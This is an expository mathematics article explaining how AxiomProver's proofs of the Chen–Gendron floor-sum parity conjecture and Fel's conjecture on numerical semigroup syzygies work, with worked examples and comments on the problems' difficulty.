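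This argument does not require n or n + 1 to be coprime to k. If k divides nb, then r = 0, both fractions round to 0, and b has no partner because b₂ must be positive. Chen and colleagues assume in their written proof that n is coprime to k, but remark that the identity holds without this assumption. AxiomProver's Lean proof, which covers only this identity, does not use the assumption.

### Step 2: the parity of each sum

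For a coprime to k, the floor sum F_k(a) is even if a is odd, and has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ if a is even. The proof begins by splitting each term. Rounding ai/k to the nearest integer gives the quotient ⌊ai/k⌋, plus 1 if the remainder is in the upper half. Adding up all the terms gives

F_k(a) = S + g,

where S is the sum of quotients in Eisenstein's lemma and g is the count in the Gauss–Schering lemma.

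If a is odd, both lemmas apply and give (−1)^S = (a/k) = (−1)^g, so S + g is even.

Eisenstein's lemma requires a to be odd, so if a is even, we apply the lemma to a + k instead, which is odd and has the same Jacobi symbol. This changes ai/k to ai/k + i, so the ith quotient increases by i and the sum of the quotients increases from S to S + T, where T = 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. Eisenstein's lemma now gives (a/k) = (−1)^(S + T), and the Gauss–Schering lemma still gives (a/k) = (−1)^g. So S + T and g have the same parity, and therefore F_k(a) = S + g has the same parity as T.

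The last step is to compare the parities of T and ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. If k increases by 8, then m increases by 4, T by the even number 4m + 10, and ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ by 2. Neither parity changes, so checking one value of k for each odd remainder modulo 8 is enough.

| k | Remainder modulo 8 | m | T | ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ | Parity of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 | even |
| 11 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 | odd |
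| 13 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 3 | odd |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 4 | even |

### Step 3: one even number and one odd number

Exactly one of n and n + 1 is even. The conjecture assumes that both are coprime to k, so Step 2 applies to each. The floor sum for the odd number is even, and the floor sum for the even number has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. By Step 1, N_k(n) is the difference between these two sums, so it also has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, which proves the conjecture.

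The proof also shows why n does not affect the parity. The value of each floor sum depends on its argument in a complicated way, but the sum's parity depends only on k and on whether the argument is even or odd.

Here is the calculation for k = 11 and n = 3, where m = 5.

| b | Remainder of 3b | 3b/11 rounded | 4b/11 rounded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
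| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | F₁₁(3) = 4 | F₁₁(4) = 5 | 1 |

The only pair is (5, 4), whose sum is 9. For b = 1 and b = 4 the remainder is in the lower half, but the sums 1 + 3 and 4 + 1 are less than the required 6. For b = 2 and b = 3 the remainder is in the upper half. So N₁₁(3) = 1, which agrees with 5 − 4.

The parities also match Step 2. When a = 3, we have S = 2 and g = 2, so S + g = 4 is even. When a = 4, we have S = 3 and g = 2, so S + g = 5 is odd, as is T = 15. Both ⌊12/4⌋ = 3 and N₁₁(3) are odd, and (2/11) = −1.

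### What happens without coprimality

The proof uses the condition on n and n + 1 only in Step 2. The values of F_k(a) for three small k show its effect.

| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₇(a) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | | | | |
| F₉(a) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | | |
| F₁₁(a) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

By Step 1, the gap between neighbouring entries in a row is N_k(n). In the row for 7, where (2/7) = +1, every entry is even, so every gap is even. In the row for 11, where (2/11) = −1, the entries alternate between even and odd, so every gap is odd.

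The symbol (2/9) is +1, so every entry in the row for 9 should be even, but the entries for a = 3 and a = 6 are odd. These are the only values of a in the row that share a factor with 9.

In the counterexample from the previous section, n = 2, the count is 1 instead of an even number. The identity from Step 1 still holds, since F₉(3) − F₉(2) = 3 − 2 = 1. The count is not even because F₉(3) is odd, although 3 is odd.

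The folding trick fails here because the first four multiples of 3 leave the remainders 3, 6, 0 and 3 modulo 9, which fold to 3, 3, 0 and 3 instead of the numbers 1 to 4 in some order. Both lemmas therefore fail, and (3/9) is 0, which is not a power of −1. The same failure occurs for n = 3, 5 and 6, each of which also gives a count of 1.

### A simpler formula for the parity of a surface

The link to (2/k) also simplifies the number n_k(μ) in the parity formulas for spheres and tori. Chen and Gendron defined it by counting the prime factors that leave remainder 3 or 5 modulo 8. By the rule for (2/k), these are the primes q with (2/q) = −1. So multiplying the symbols for the prime factors of an odd number d gives +1 if d has an even number of such factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number.

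Chen and colleagues use this to restate the definition. For a list μ = (m₁, …, m_r), let dᵢ = gcd(mᵢ, k). Then n_k(μ) is the number of entries mᵢ for which (2/dᵢ) differs from (2/k).

The earlier example, a sphere with k = 15 and orders −6, −10 and −14, has μ = (−3, −5, −7). The greatest common divisors of its entries with 15 are 3, 5 and 1, with (2/3) = (2/5) = −1 and (2/1) = +1. Since (2/15) = +1, the first two entries count, so n₁₅(μ) = 2, as before.

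Only the parity of n_k(μ) matters. Since n_k(μ) is the number of entries dᵢ for which (2/dᵢ)(2/k) = −1, the product of these expressions over all r entries is (−1)^(n_k(μ)). That product also equals (2/D), where D = k^r × d₁ × … × d_r. So n_k(μ) is even if D has remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8, and odd if the remainder is 3 or 5.

In the example, D = 15³ × 3 × 5 × 1 = 15⁴. This is the square of an odd number, so it leaves remainder 1 and the parity is even. For the sphere made of two equilateral triangles, k = 3 and all three greatest common divisors are 1, so D = 27. This leaves remainder 3, so the parity is odd.

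For a torus, the formula adds d + 1, where d is the rotation number. The test with D therefore gives the right answer when d is odd and the wrong answer when d is even.

### A proof without Jacobi symbols

The proof uses Jacobi symbols, which do not appear in the original statement of the conjecture, but they can be removed. Step 2 uses them to compare S with g, and the folding trick can do this directly.

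The multiples a, 2a, …, ma add up to aT. They also add up to kS plus the sum of their remainders. Folding a remainder r into k − r changes its parity, because k is odd, and the folded remainders are 1 to m in some order, with sum T. So the original remainders, g of which need folding, have a sum with the parity of T + g. Since k is odd, kS has the parity of S. Putting these together gives

aT ≡ S + T + g (mod 2), and hence F_k(a) = S + g ≡ (a − 1)T (mod 2).

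The right-hand side is even when a is odd and has the same parity as T when a is even, which is all that Step 2 needs. Textbooks use essentially this calculation to derive Eisenstein's lemma from Gauss's. It works for every odd k, prime or composite, so the proof does not need the less familiar composite versions of the two lemmas.

The floor-sum identity is therefore the essential part of the proof. The Jacobi symbol accounts for the remainders modulo 8, gives the shorter formula for n_k(μ), and suggests lemmas about sums of quotients. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues call the reduction to the floor sum the "key elusive step".

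### How hard was the problem?

AxiomProver proved the conjecture by finding a way to connect ingredients that are all classical. Chen and Gendron had come close to the right-hand side of the new equation. They had noted that the number of prime factors of k with remainder 3 or 5 modulo 8 has the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. In terms of Jacobi symbols, this means that (2/k) is the product of the symbols for the prime factors of k. But they did not have an expression for N_k(n) to which the classical lemmas apply.

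According to the news article *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems*, Dawei Chen also spent hours prompting ChatGPT for a proof, without success, before he mentioned the problem to Ken Ono.

Number theorists have said little in public about the result, and no independent proof seems to have appeared. In *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2026) started on the Lean community's chat forum, the mathematician Adam Topaz examined the Lean file for the floor-sum identity, mistaking it for the proof of Fel's conjecture. He found that it needed only elementary parts of Mathlib, such as finite sums, integer inequalities and congruences, and a few tactics for routine algebra. He judged the mathematics to be very far from "theory building", the term Axiom Math had used in announcing the proof of Fel's conjecture.

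A short elementary proof does not show how hard the problem was. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow argued that a problem's difficulty is usually hard to judge until many people have tried it, and that some problems defeat many people before someone finds a simple solution. He was speaking of Fel's conjecture, but the point applies here too. Few number theorists seem to have worked on the Chen–Gendron conjecture, which appeared in an appendix to a long paper on geometry. A specialist in quadratic reciprocity might have recognized the sums quickly, but few would have had a reason to read the appendix.

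## Fel's conjecture on numerical semigroups

With an unlimited supply of coins worth 3 and 5, one can pay 3, 5, 6 and every whole amount from 8 upward, but not 1, 2, 4 or 7. The coin problem is to find the largest whole amount one cannot pay with a given set of coins. *An Algebraic Proof for the Identities for Degree of Syzygies* (Kumar and Martino, 2011) traces the problem to J. J. Sylvester in 1884. For two coins worth a and b with no common factor, the answer is ab − a − b, which is 7 for 3 and 5. For three or more coins, no polynomial in the coin values gives the answer.

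Leonid Fel of the Technion studied all the unpayable amounts together. He conjectured a formula that connects them with the degrees of certain algebraic relations called syzygies.

### Gaps and their power sums

The amounts one can pay, including 0, form a numerical semigroup S. The coin values are its generators, and ⟨3, 5⟩ denotes the semigroup generated by 3 and 5. In general there are m generators d₁, …, d_m, and we leave out any coin that the other coins can replace. The generators must have no common factor greater than 1. With coins worth 4 and 6, for example, one could pay only even amounts, so infinitely many amounts would be missing.

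The gaps of S are the positive integers not in S, and there are finitely many of them. For each r, the gap power sum G_r is the sum of the rth powers of the gaps. The gaps of ⟨3, 5⟩ are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so G₀ = 4 is the number of gaps, G₁ = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14, G₂ = 70 and G₃ = 416. The first n power sums of n numbers determine those numbers, so the gap power sums determine the gaps.

### The Hilbert numerator

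The Hilbert series H_S(z) is the sum of z^s over all s in S. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it begins 1 + z^3 + z^5 + z^6 + z^8 + z^9 and then contains every higher power. Here z is only a placeholder whose exponents record the payable amounts. Since the payable amounts and the gaps together make up all the nonnegative integers,

H_S(z) = 1/(1 − z) − (z + z^2 + z^4 + z^7).

A second formula comes from counting ways to pay. Expanding 1/((1 − z^3)(1 − z^5)) gives a series in which the coefficient of z^s is the number of ways to pay s with 3s and 5s. The first amount with two ways is 15, as five 3s or three 5s, and every later repetition comes from making the same exchange. Multiplying by 1 − z^15 removes the repetitions, so

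H_S(z) = (1 − z^15)/((1 − z^3)(1 − z^5)).

For any numerical semigroup, multiplying H_S(z) by the product of the factors 1 − z^(dᵢ) gives a polynomial, the Hilbert numerator Q_S(z). For ⟨3, 5⟩ it is 1 − z^15. The degree of Q_S minus the sum of the generators always equals the largest gap, which for ⟨3, 5⟩ is 15 − 8 = 7.

### Syzygies

With more coins, the exchanges become more complicated, and the numerator has more terms. Take coins worth 4, 7 and 9, which Kumar and Martino use as an example. Three amounts give the basic exchanges:

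| Amount | Two ways to pay | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 7 + 9 | x⁴ − yw = 0 |
| 18 | 9 + 9 = 4 + 7 + 7 | w² − xy² = 0 |
| 21 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 | y³ − x³w = 0 |

The last column shows each exchange as an equation in x = t^4, y = t^7 and w = t^9, where each payment is a product of these variables. Every other relation between x, y and w follows from the three in this column.

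The three relations also depend on one another. Expanding the brackets shows that

w(x⁴ − yw) + y(w² − xy²) + x(y³ − x³w) = 0

for any x, y and w, whether or not they are powers of t. This is a relation among relations. Each of its terms represents an amount of 25, so its degree is 25. Multiplying the same three brackets by y², x³ and w instead gives another, of degree 30.

The name "syzygy" covers both levels, and the Hilbert numerator records all five degrees:

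Q_S(z) = 1 − z^16 − z^18 − z^21 + z^25 + z^30.

The signs alternate from level to level. With m generators there are m − 1 levels, so ⟨3, 5⟩ has only one. Its single syzygy, x⁵ − y³ = 0 with x = t³ and y = t⁵, has degree 15.

### Fel's identities of 2009

Fel combined the syzygy degrees into alternating power sums. The sum C_r adds the rth powers of the degrees at the first level, subtracts those at the second, adds those at the third, and so on. Equivalently, C_r is the sum over all n of n^r times the coefficient of z^n in 1 − Q_S(z), where Q_S(z) is the Hilbert numerator. For ⟨3, 5⟩ this gives C_r = 15^r.

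Chen and colleagues use this sign in their proof of the conjecture and their worked examples, but the definition of C_r in their introduction has the opposite sign. That definition would give −15^r for ⟨3, 5⟩, so it is a misprint.

Fel (2009), in *New Identities for Degrees of Syzygies in Numerical Semigroups*, proved that the first few of these sums do not depend on the gaps. Let π_m be the product of the m generators. Then

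- C_r = 0 for r from 1 to m − 2, and
- C_(m−1) = (−1)^m × (m − 1)! × π_m.

For ⟨4, 7, 9⟩, the first-level degrees 16, 18 and 21 add up to 55, and so do the second-level degrees 25 and 30, so C₁ = 0. The sums of their squares are 1,021 and 1,525, so C₂ = −504, which is −2 × 4 × 7 × 9. With four generators, C₁ and C₂ are both 0. For example, ⟨5, 6, 8, 9⟩ has 17 syzygy degrees over three levels, and the alternating sums of the degrees and of their squares are both 0.

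Fel derived the identities from Sylvester's theory of the number of ways to pay an amount. Kumar and Martino found a shorter algebraic proof in 2011. Near z = 1, the Hilbert series behaves like 1/(1 − z), because S contains all but finitely many whole numbers. Each of the m factors 1 − z^(dᵢ) is divisible by 1 − z, so their product is divisible by (1 − z)^m. One factor of 1 − z cancels against the Hilbert series, so Q_S(z) is divisible by (1 − z)^(m−1). Its derivatives of order less than m − 1 are therefore 0 at z = 1, which leads to the vanishing sums. The derivative of order m − 1 gives the formula for C_(m−1).

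### The later sums and K_p

From C_m onward, the gaps affect the result. Fel (2020), in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, wrote these later sums as

C_(m+p) = (−1)^m × π_m × (m + p)!/p! × K_p, for p = 0, 1, 2, …

This equation defines K_p, which is C_(m+p) divided by some predictable factors. For ⟨3, 5⟩, where m = 2 and π₂ = 15, the equation becomes 15^(p+2) = 15(p + 1)(p + 2)K_p. So K₀ = 225/30 = 7.5 and K₁ = 3,375/90 = 37.5.

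Fel then looked for formulas for K_p in terms of the gaps and the generators. Let σ_k be the sum of the kth powers of the generators, and let δ_k = (σ_k − 1)/2^k. The first four formulas are

- K₀ = G₀ + δ₁
- K₁ = G₁ + (σ₁/2)G₀ + (3δ₁² + δ₂)/6
- K₂ = G₂ + σ₁G₁ + ((3σ₁² + σ₂)/12)G₀ + δ₁(δ₁² + δ₂)/3
- K₃ = G₃ + (3σ₁/2)G₂ + ((3σ₁² + σ₂)/4)G₁ + (σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8)G₀ + (15δ₁⁴ + 30δ₁²δ₂ + 5δ₂² − 2δ₄)/60

These results are exact and hold for every numerical semigroup. Fel obtained them by differentiating the Hilbert numerator repeatedly at z = 1. Each derivative mixes the sum C_r he wanted with all the earlier ones, so he had to substitute every previous result to isolate the new one. The derivatives also grow quickly, since they involve products over all the generators. For K₄, K₅ and K₆ he used Mathematica, and the intermediate expressions were too long to print. Beyond K₆, he reported "enormous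 technical difficulties" even with Mathematica.

The seven formulas had a visible pattern, however, and Fel stated it as a conjecture in the same paper, in December 2020. Some accounts overstate the conjecture's age. For example, wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) calls it "decade-old", which would fit the 2009 identities better.

### The polynomials T_n

The pattern involves a sequence of polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂, … that Fel had already met in a special class of semigroups. For some sets of m coins, only m − 1 basic exchanges are needed, and the Hilbert numerator then splits into factors. Coins worth 4, 5 and 6 are an example. The exchanges are 5 + 5 = 4 + 6 and 4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6, and

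Q_S(z) = (1 − z^10)(1 − z^12) = 1 − z^10 − z^12 + z^22.

So C_r = 10^r + 12^r − 22^r, where the degree 22 is 10 + 12. With more exchanges, the degrees are the sums of all possible selections of the basic degrees.

In *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups*, Fel (2020) studied these alternating sums with arbitrary numbers in place of the degrees. For two numbers x and y, the sum x^n + y^n − (x + y)^n is divisible by xy, and dividing it by −n(n − 1)xy gives T_(n−2)(x, y). When n = 3, for example, the sum is −3xy(x + y), so T₁(x, y) = (x + y)/2. The definition for m numbers is similar.

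T_n(x₁, …, x_m) is also the average value of (u₁ + … + u_m)^n, where each u_i is chosen independently at random between 0 and x_i, with every value equally likely. T₀ is always 1, and T₁ is half the sum of the x's. For a single number x, T_n(x) = x^n/(n + 1).

The order of the x's does not matter, so one can write T_n in terms of their power sums. If the x's are the generators, the first few polynomials are

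- T₁(σ) = σ₁/2
- T₂(σ) = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12
- T₃(σ) = σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8
- T₄(σ) = (15σ₁⁴ + 30σ₁²σ₂ + 5σ₂² − 2σ₄)/240

Chen and colleagues call the polynomials universal because the same expressions hold for any number of generators. Writing T_n in this form also lets other quantities replace the power sums. T_n(δ) denotes T_n with every σ_k replaced by δ_k.

All the coefficients in Fel's formulas come from these polynomials. In K₂, for example, the coefficient of G₀ is T₂(σ), and the coefficient of G₁ is 2T₁(σ). The terms without gaps contain the same polynomials in δ. The last term of K₁, for instance, is 2T₂(δ).

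### Statement of the conjecture

Fel's conjecture is that for every numerical semigroup and every p ≥ 0,

K_p = Σ (p choose r) T_(p−r)(σ) G_r + (2^(p+1)/(p + 1)) T_(p+1)(δ),

where the sum runs over r from 0 to p, and (p choose r) is the binomial coefficient p!/(r!(p − r)!).

The left-hand side comes from the syzygy degrees. The right-hand side uses only the generators and the gaps, so one can calculate it without finding the syzygies.

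The sum resembles the expansion of a pth power, and Fel abbreviates it as (T(σ) + G)^p. The description by averages explains why. Each gap g contributes the average value of a pth power, where the number being raised to that power is g plus a random number between 0 and dᵢ for every generator dᵢ. The contributions of all the gaps add up to the first part of the formula. For ⟨3, 5⟩ and p = 1, the random numbers add 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 on average, so the gaps 1, 2, 4 and 7 contribute 5, 6, 8 and 11, which add up to 30.

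In the last term, the factor 2^(p+1) cancels the powers of 2 in the δ's, because every term of T_(p+1) is a product of power sums whose subscripts, counted with repetition, add up to p + 1. The last term is therefore T_(p+1)/(p + 1) with each σ_k replaced by σ_k − 1. Removing a coin worth 1 from the list would also subtract 1 from every power sum, although the list contains no such coin.

### Numerical tests

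For ⟨3, 5⟩, σ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 3² + 5² = 34, so δ₁ = 7/2 = 3.5 and δ₂ = 33/4 = 8.25. The formula gives

- K₀ = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, and
- K₁ = 14 + 4 × 4 + (3 × 3.5² + 8.25)/6 = 30 + 7.5 = 37.5.

Both agree with the values from the syzygy degree 15. The next table continues the comparison.

| p | K_p from the syzygy: 15^(p+1)/((p + 1)(p + 2)) | Terms with gaps | Last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
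| 1 | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 281.25 | 257 1/3 | 23 11/12 |
| 3 | 2,531.25 | 2,439 | 92.25 |
| 7 | 35,595,703.125 | 35,547,199.5 | 48,503.625 |

The last two entries in every row add up to K_p. The first four rows only confirm formulas that Fel had already proved. p = 7 is the first case he had not calculated.

The row for p = 3 also settles a discrepancy. Chen and colleagues print the coefficient of G₁ in K₃ as (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12, whereas Fel's paper has 4 in the denominator. The general formula gives 3T₂(σ), which agrees with Fel. For ⟨3, 5⟩, the terms of K₃ are then

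416 + 840 + 791 + 392 + 92.25 = 2,531.25,

as required. With 12 in the denominator, the third term would be about 264 instead of 791, and the total would be about 2,004. The misprint does not affect the proof, which uses the general formula.

A semigroup with two generators has only one syzygy, so it tests only a special case. The semigroup ⟨4, 7, 9⟩ has five, and its gaps are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10. The syzygy degrees give C₃ = 19,189 − 42,625 = −23,436, and dividing by −252 × 3! gives K₀ = 15.5. The formula also gives 6 + 19/2 = 15.5. Both calculations give K₁ = 138 1/6.

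### What the formula is useful for

Fel wanted the formula partly to find out how many of the gap power sums are independent. A semigroup has only finitely many syzygy degrees, so its sums C_r cannot all be independent, and neither can the K_p. For three generators with five syzygy degrees, as in ⟨4, 7, 9⟩, he found an explicit equation relating K₀, K₁, K₂ and K₃. He had exact formulas for these four, so he could turn the equation into one relating the generators to G₀, G₁, G₂ and G₃.

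Semigroups with more generators usually have more syzygies, and the corresponding equations involve K_p for larger p. In the general case, Fel translated these equations into statements about gaps by assuming the conjecture. The proof removes that assumption.

### The connection with Ramanujan

The polynomials T_n also appear in work that began with Srinivasa Ramanujan. In his "lost notebook", which dates from about 1920, Ramanujan defined a sequence of series U_2n(q), each a quotient of two other series. The denominator is always 1 − 3q + 5q^3 − 7q^6 + …, whose coefficients are the odd numbers with alternating signs and whose exponents are the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, …. The numerator is the same series with each coefficient raised to the power 2n + 1.

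For n = 1, the numerator begins 1 − 27q + 125q^3, and the division gives 1 − 24q − 72q^2 − …. This is the Eisenstein series E₂, in which the coefficient of q^m is −24 times the sum of the divisors of m. Ramanujan conjectured that all the U_2n are quasimodular forms, a class of series that includes E₂ and has strong symmetry properties. Bruce Berndt and colleagues confirmed this in the early 2000s.

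Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025), in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*, combined Ramanujan's series with another classical one, θ = 1 + 2q + 2q^4 + 2q^9 + …, to produce a new sequence of quasimodular forms Y_n. For n = 2 the result is

Y₂ = (3θ⁴ + E₂)/12.

Replacing θ² with σ₁ and E₂ with σ₂ turns this into (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12, which is T₂(σ). They proved that the same replacement turns Y_n into T_n for every n, with the Eisenstein series E₄, E₆, … becoming σ₄, σ₆, …. So σ₃, σ₅ and the later odd power sums never appear in T_n, which is hard to see from Fel's definition.

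They used the connection to prove two of Fel's other conjectures about the T_n. The first concerns the number of ways to pay an amount s with given coins. This number is a polynomial in s plus corrections that involve periodic functions of s, and the polynomial's coefficients contain a sequence f_n that closely resembles T_n. Fel had conjectured that for n ≥ 2, changing the sign of every even power sum in T_n gives f_n. For example, f₂ = (3σ₁² − σ₂)/12.

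The second conjecture expresses each T_n with odd n in terms of T₁ and the polynomials with even n. Its coefficients involve the tangent numbers 1, 2, 16, …, which come from the power series of the tangent function. The first case is T₃ = 3T₁T₂ − 2T₁³. For the generators 3 and 5, the right side is 226 − 128 = 98, which equals T₃(σ).

The conjecture about syzygies was still open when Amdeberhan and colleagues, including Ken Ono of Axiom Math, restated it in their paper. Axiom Math gave this renewed interest in the T_n as one reason for choosing the problem. Chen and colleagues published their proof in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, where the paper on quasimodular forms had also appeared.

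In announcing the proof, Axiom Math described the conjecture as "linking syzygies to Ramanujan's identities" and reproduced a passage from the notebook in Ramanujan's handwriting. The 2025 paper had already established this link, which is between Ramanujan's series and the polynomials T_n. Chen and colleagues include it as historical background and state that their proof does not use it. The proof starts from the two formulas for the Hilbert series and substitutes e^t for z.

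## How Fel's conjecture was proved

Fel's formula involves the powers of three kinds of numbers: the syzygy degrees, the gaps and the generators. It is an infinite list of formulas, one for each p. In their proof, Chen and colleagues replace z with e^t. This collects the power sums of each kind into a single series, so the whole list becomes one equation.

### Powers as coefficients

The exponential function has the series e^t = 1 + t + t²/2! + t³/3! + …. The gap 7 of the semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩ appears in the Hilbert series calculation as the term z⁷. Setting z = e^t turns that term into

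e^(7t) = 1 + 7t + 7²t²/2! + 7³t³/3! + …

The coefficient of t^n is now 7^n/n!, so multiplying the coefficient of t³ by 3!, for example, gives 7³. The exponential generating function of a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … is the series whose coefficient of t^n is a_n/n!.

Adding such series adds the powers. Let Φ_S(z) be the gap polynomial, which is the sum of z^g over all gaps g. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it is z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷, and

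Φ_S(e^t) = 4 + 14t + 70t²/2! + 416t³/3! + …

The numbers 4, 14, 70 and 416 are the gap power sums G₀, G₁, G₂ and G₃.

Similarly, the syzygy degrees are the exponents in 1 − Q_S(z), where Q_S is the Hilbert numerator, and the terms have the signs needed for the alternating sums C_n. So 1 − Q_S(e^t) is the exponential generating function of C₀, C₁, C₂, …. For ⟨3, 5⟩, it is e^(15t).

### The generators

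The generators enter through the denominator of the Hilbert series, P_S(z), which is the product of the factors 1 − z^(dᵢ). After the substitution, each factor 1 − e^(dᵢt) begins with −dᵢt. Taking these first terms out of all m factors gives

P_S(e^t) = (−1)^m π_m t^m A(t),

where π_m is the product of the generators and A(t) is the product of the m factors (e^(dᵢt) − 1)/(dᵢt).

A(t) is the exponential generating function of Fel's polynomials T_n(σ). This follows from the description of T_n as an average. If u is a random number between 0 and d, the average of e^(ut) is (e^(dt) − 1)/(dt). With one independent random number uᵢ for each generator, the average of e^((u₁ + … + u_m)t) is the product of the individual averages, which is A(t). The coefficient of t^n in A(t) is therefore the average of (u₁ + … + u_m)^n divided by n!, or T_n(σ)/n!.

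Chen and colleagues check the same fact against Fel's original definition. For two numbers x and y, expanding the product gives

(1 − e^(xt))(1 − e^(yt)) = 1 − e^(xt) − e^(yt) + e^((x+y)t).

For n ≥ 1, n! times the coefficient of t^n is (x + y)^n − x^n − y^n, which is Fel's alternating sum with its sign reversed. With more variables, the expansion gives the sums over all selections in the same way.

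### Removing a variable equal to 1

The last term of Fel's formula contains δ_k = (σ_k − 1)/2^k instead of σ_k. The series that produces it is

B(t) = A(t) × t/(e^t − 1).

In A(t), a generator d contributes the factor (e^(dt) − 1)/(dt), so a generator equal to 1 would contribute (e^t − 1)/t. Dividing by that factor removes one such generator, which lowers every power sum σ_k by 1.

The division needs some justification, because the list of generators usually contains no 1. Chen and colleagues introduce fictitious variables whose kth powers add up to σ_k − 1. Logarithms give the same result without them. For any x,

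log((e^(xt) − 1)/(xt)) = xt/2 + x²t²/24 − x⁴t⁴/2880 + …

Adding up these series for all the generators gives

log A(t) = σ₁t/2 + σ₂t²/24 − σ₄t⁴/2880 + …

To get log B(t), we subtract the same series with x = 1, which replaces each σ_k with σ_k − 1. So the coefficient of t^n in B(t) is T_n/n! with every σ_k lowered by 1.

Rubinstein (2025), in *A New Class of Relations for Homogeneous Symmetric Polynomials*, gives the general coefficient in this logarithm, which is a multiple of a Bernoulli number. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions in which every odd-numbered term after the first is 0, so σ₃, σ₅ and the later odd power sums never appear in T_n.

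The powers of 2 in the δ's only divide T_n by 2^n, so B(t) is the exponential generating function of 2^n T_n(δ).

B(t) also describes an average. Combining the factor t/(e^t − 1) with the factor for one generator d gives

(1 + e^t + e^(2t) + … + e^((d−1)t))/d,

which is the average of e^(jt) over the whole numbers j from 0 to d − 1. So for one generator, B(t) uses a random whole number where A(t) uses a random real number. For ⟨3, 5⟩, the whole number is 0, 1 or 2, with average 1, and the real number between 0 and 5 has average 2.5. Their sum, 3.5, is the coefficient of t in B(t).

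The first coefficients of the four series for ⟨3, 5⟩ are as follows.

| Series | Generates | Constant term | t | t² | t³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Q_S(e^t) | C_n | 1 | 15 | 112.5 | 562.5 |
| Φ_S(e^t) | G_n | 4 | 14 | 35 | 69 1/3 |
| A(t) | T_n(σ) | 1 | 4 | 9 5/12 | 16 1/3 |
| B(t) | 2^n T_n(δ) | 1 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 23/24 |

### The master identity

The two formulas for the Hilbert series together give

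Φ_S(z) = 1/(1 − z) − Q_S(z)/P_S(z).

Substituting z = e^t at this stage would cause trouble, because t = 0 corresponds to z = 1, where 1/(1 − z) is infinite. Multiplying by P_S(z) first removes the difficulty:

Q_S(z) = P_S(z)/(1 − z) − P_S(z)Φ_S(z).

Every term is now a polynomial, since 1 − z divides each factor 1 − z^(dᵢ) of P_S(z). At z = e^t, the product P_SΦ_S becomes (−1)^m π_m t^m A(t)Φ_S(e^t). The quotient P_S/(1 − z) becomes −(−1)^m π_m t^(m−1) B(t), because dividing by 1 − e^t changes the sign, removes one power of t and turns A(t) into B(t). The result is

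1 − Q_S(e^t) = 1 + (−1)^m π_m [t^(m−1) B(t) + t^m A(t)Φ_S(e^t)].

This equation contains Fel's formula for every p.

It also contains the identities Fel published in 2009. The right-hand side has no terms between the constant term and t^(m−1), so C₁, …, C_(m−2) are 0. The coefficient of t^(m−1) is (−1)^m π_m, since B(t) begins with 1, and multiplying it by (m − 1)! gives Fel's value for C_(m−1).

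### Comparing coefficients

For the later sums, we compare the coefficients of t^(m+p) on the two sides. The coefficient on the left is C_(m+p)/(m + p)!. The coefficient on the right is (−1)^m π_m times the sum of the coefficient of t^(p+1) in B(t) and the coefficient of t^p in A(t)Φ_S(e^t).

The first number is 2^(p+1) T_(p+1)(δ)/(p + 1)!. The second comes from multiplying two series, so it is the sum over r from 0 to p of

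T_(p−r)(σ)/(p − r)! × G_r/r!.

Fel defined K_p by C_(m+p) = (−1)^m π_m × (m + p)!/p! × K_p. Comparing this with the two sides shows that K_p is p! times the sum of the two numbers. Multiplying the first by p! leaves (2^(p+1)/(p + 1)) T_(p+1)(δ). In the second, p!/(r!(p − r)!) is the binomial coefficient (p choose r). So

K_p = Σ (p choose r) T_(p−r)(σ) G_r + (2^(p+1)/(p + 1)) T_(p+1)(δ),

which is Fel's conjecture.

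For ⟨3, 5⟩ and p = 0, the relevant coefficient is that of t², which is 15²/2 = 112.5 in e^(15t). On the other side, B(t) contributes 3.5 and A(t)Φ_S(e^t) contributes its constant term, 1 × 4 = 4, so the total is 15 × (3.5 + 4) = 112.5.

The semigroup ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, another of Chen and colleagues' examples, has the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 7, and its series is e^(10t) + e^(12t) − e^(22t). Here m = 3 and π₃ = 120. The coefficient of t is 10 + 12 − 22 = 0 and that of t² is (100 + 144 − 484)/2 = −120, both of which agree with the master identity. The coefficient of t³ is (1,000 + 1,728 − 10,648)/6 = −1,320. The generators sum to 15, so B(t) contributes 14/2 = 7. The four gaps contribute 4, and −120 × (7 + 4) is also −1,320.

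### The origin of each term

In Fel's formula, the terms with gaps come from P_SΦ_S, and their binomial coefficients come from multiplying two exponential generating functions. The last term comes from P_S/(1 − z) and would be the whole formula if there were no gaps. Its subscript is p + 1 because dividing by 1 − e^t removes one power of t, so the relevant coefficient of B(t) is one place further along. This shift also explains the p + 1 in the denominator.

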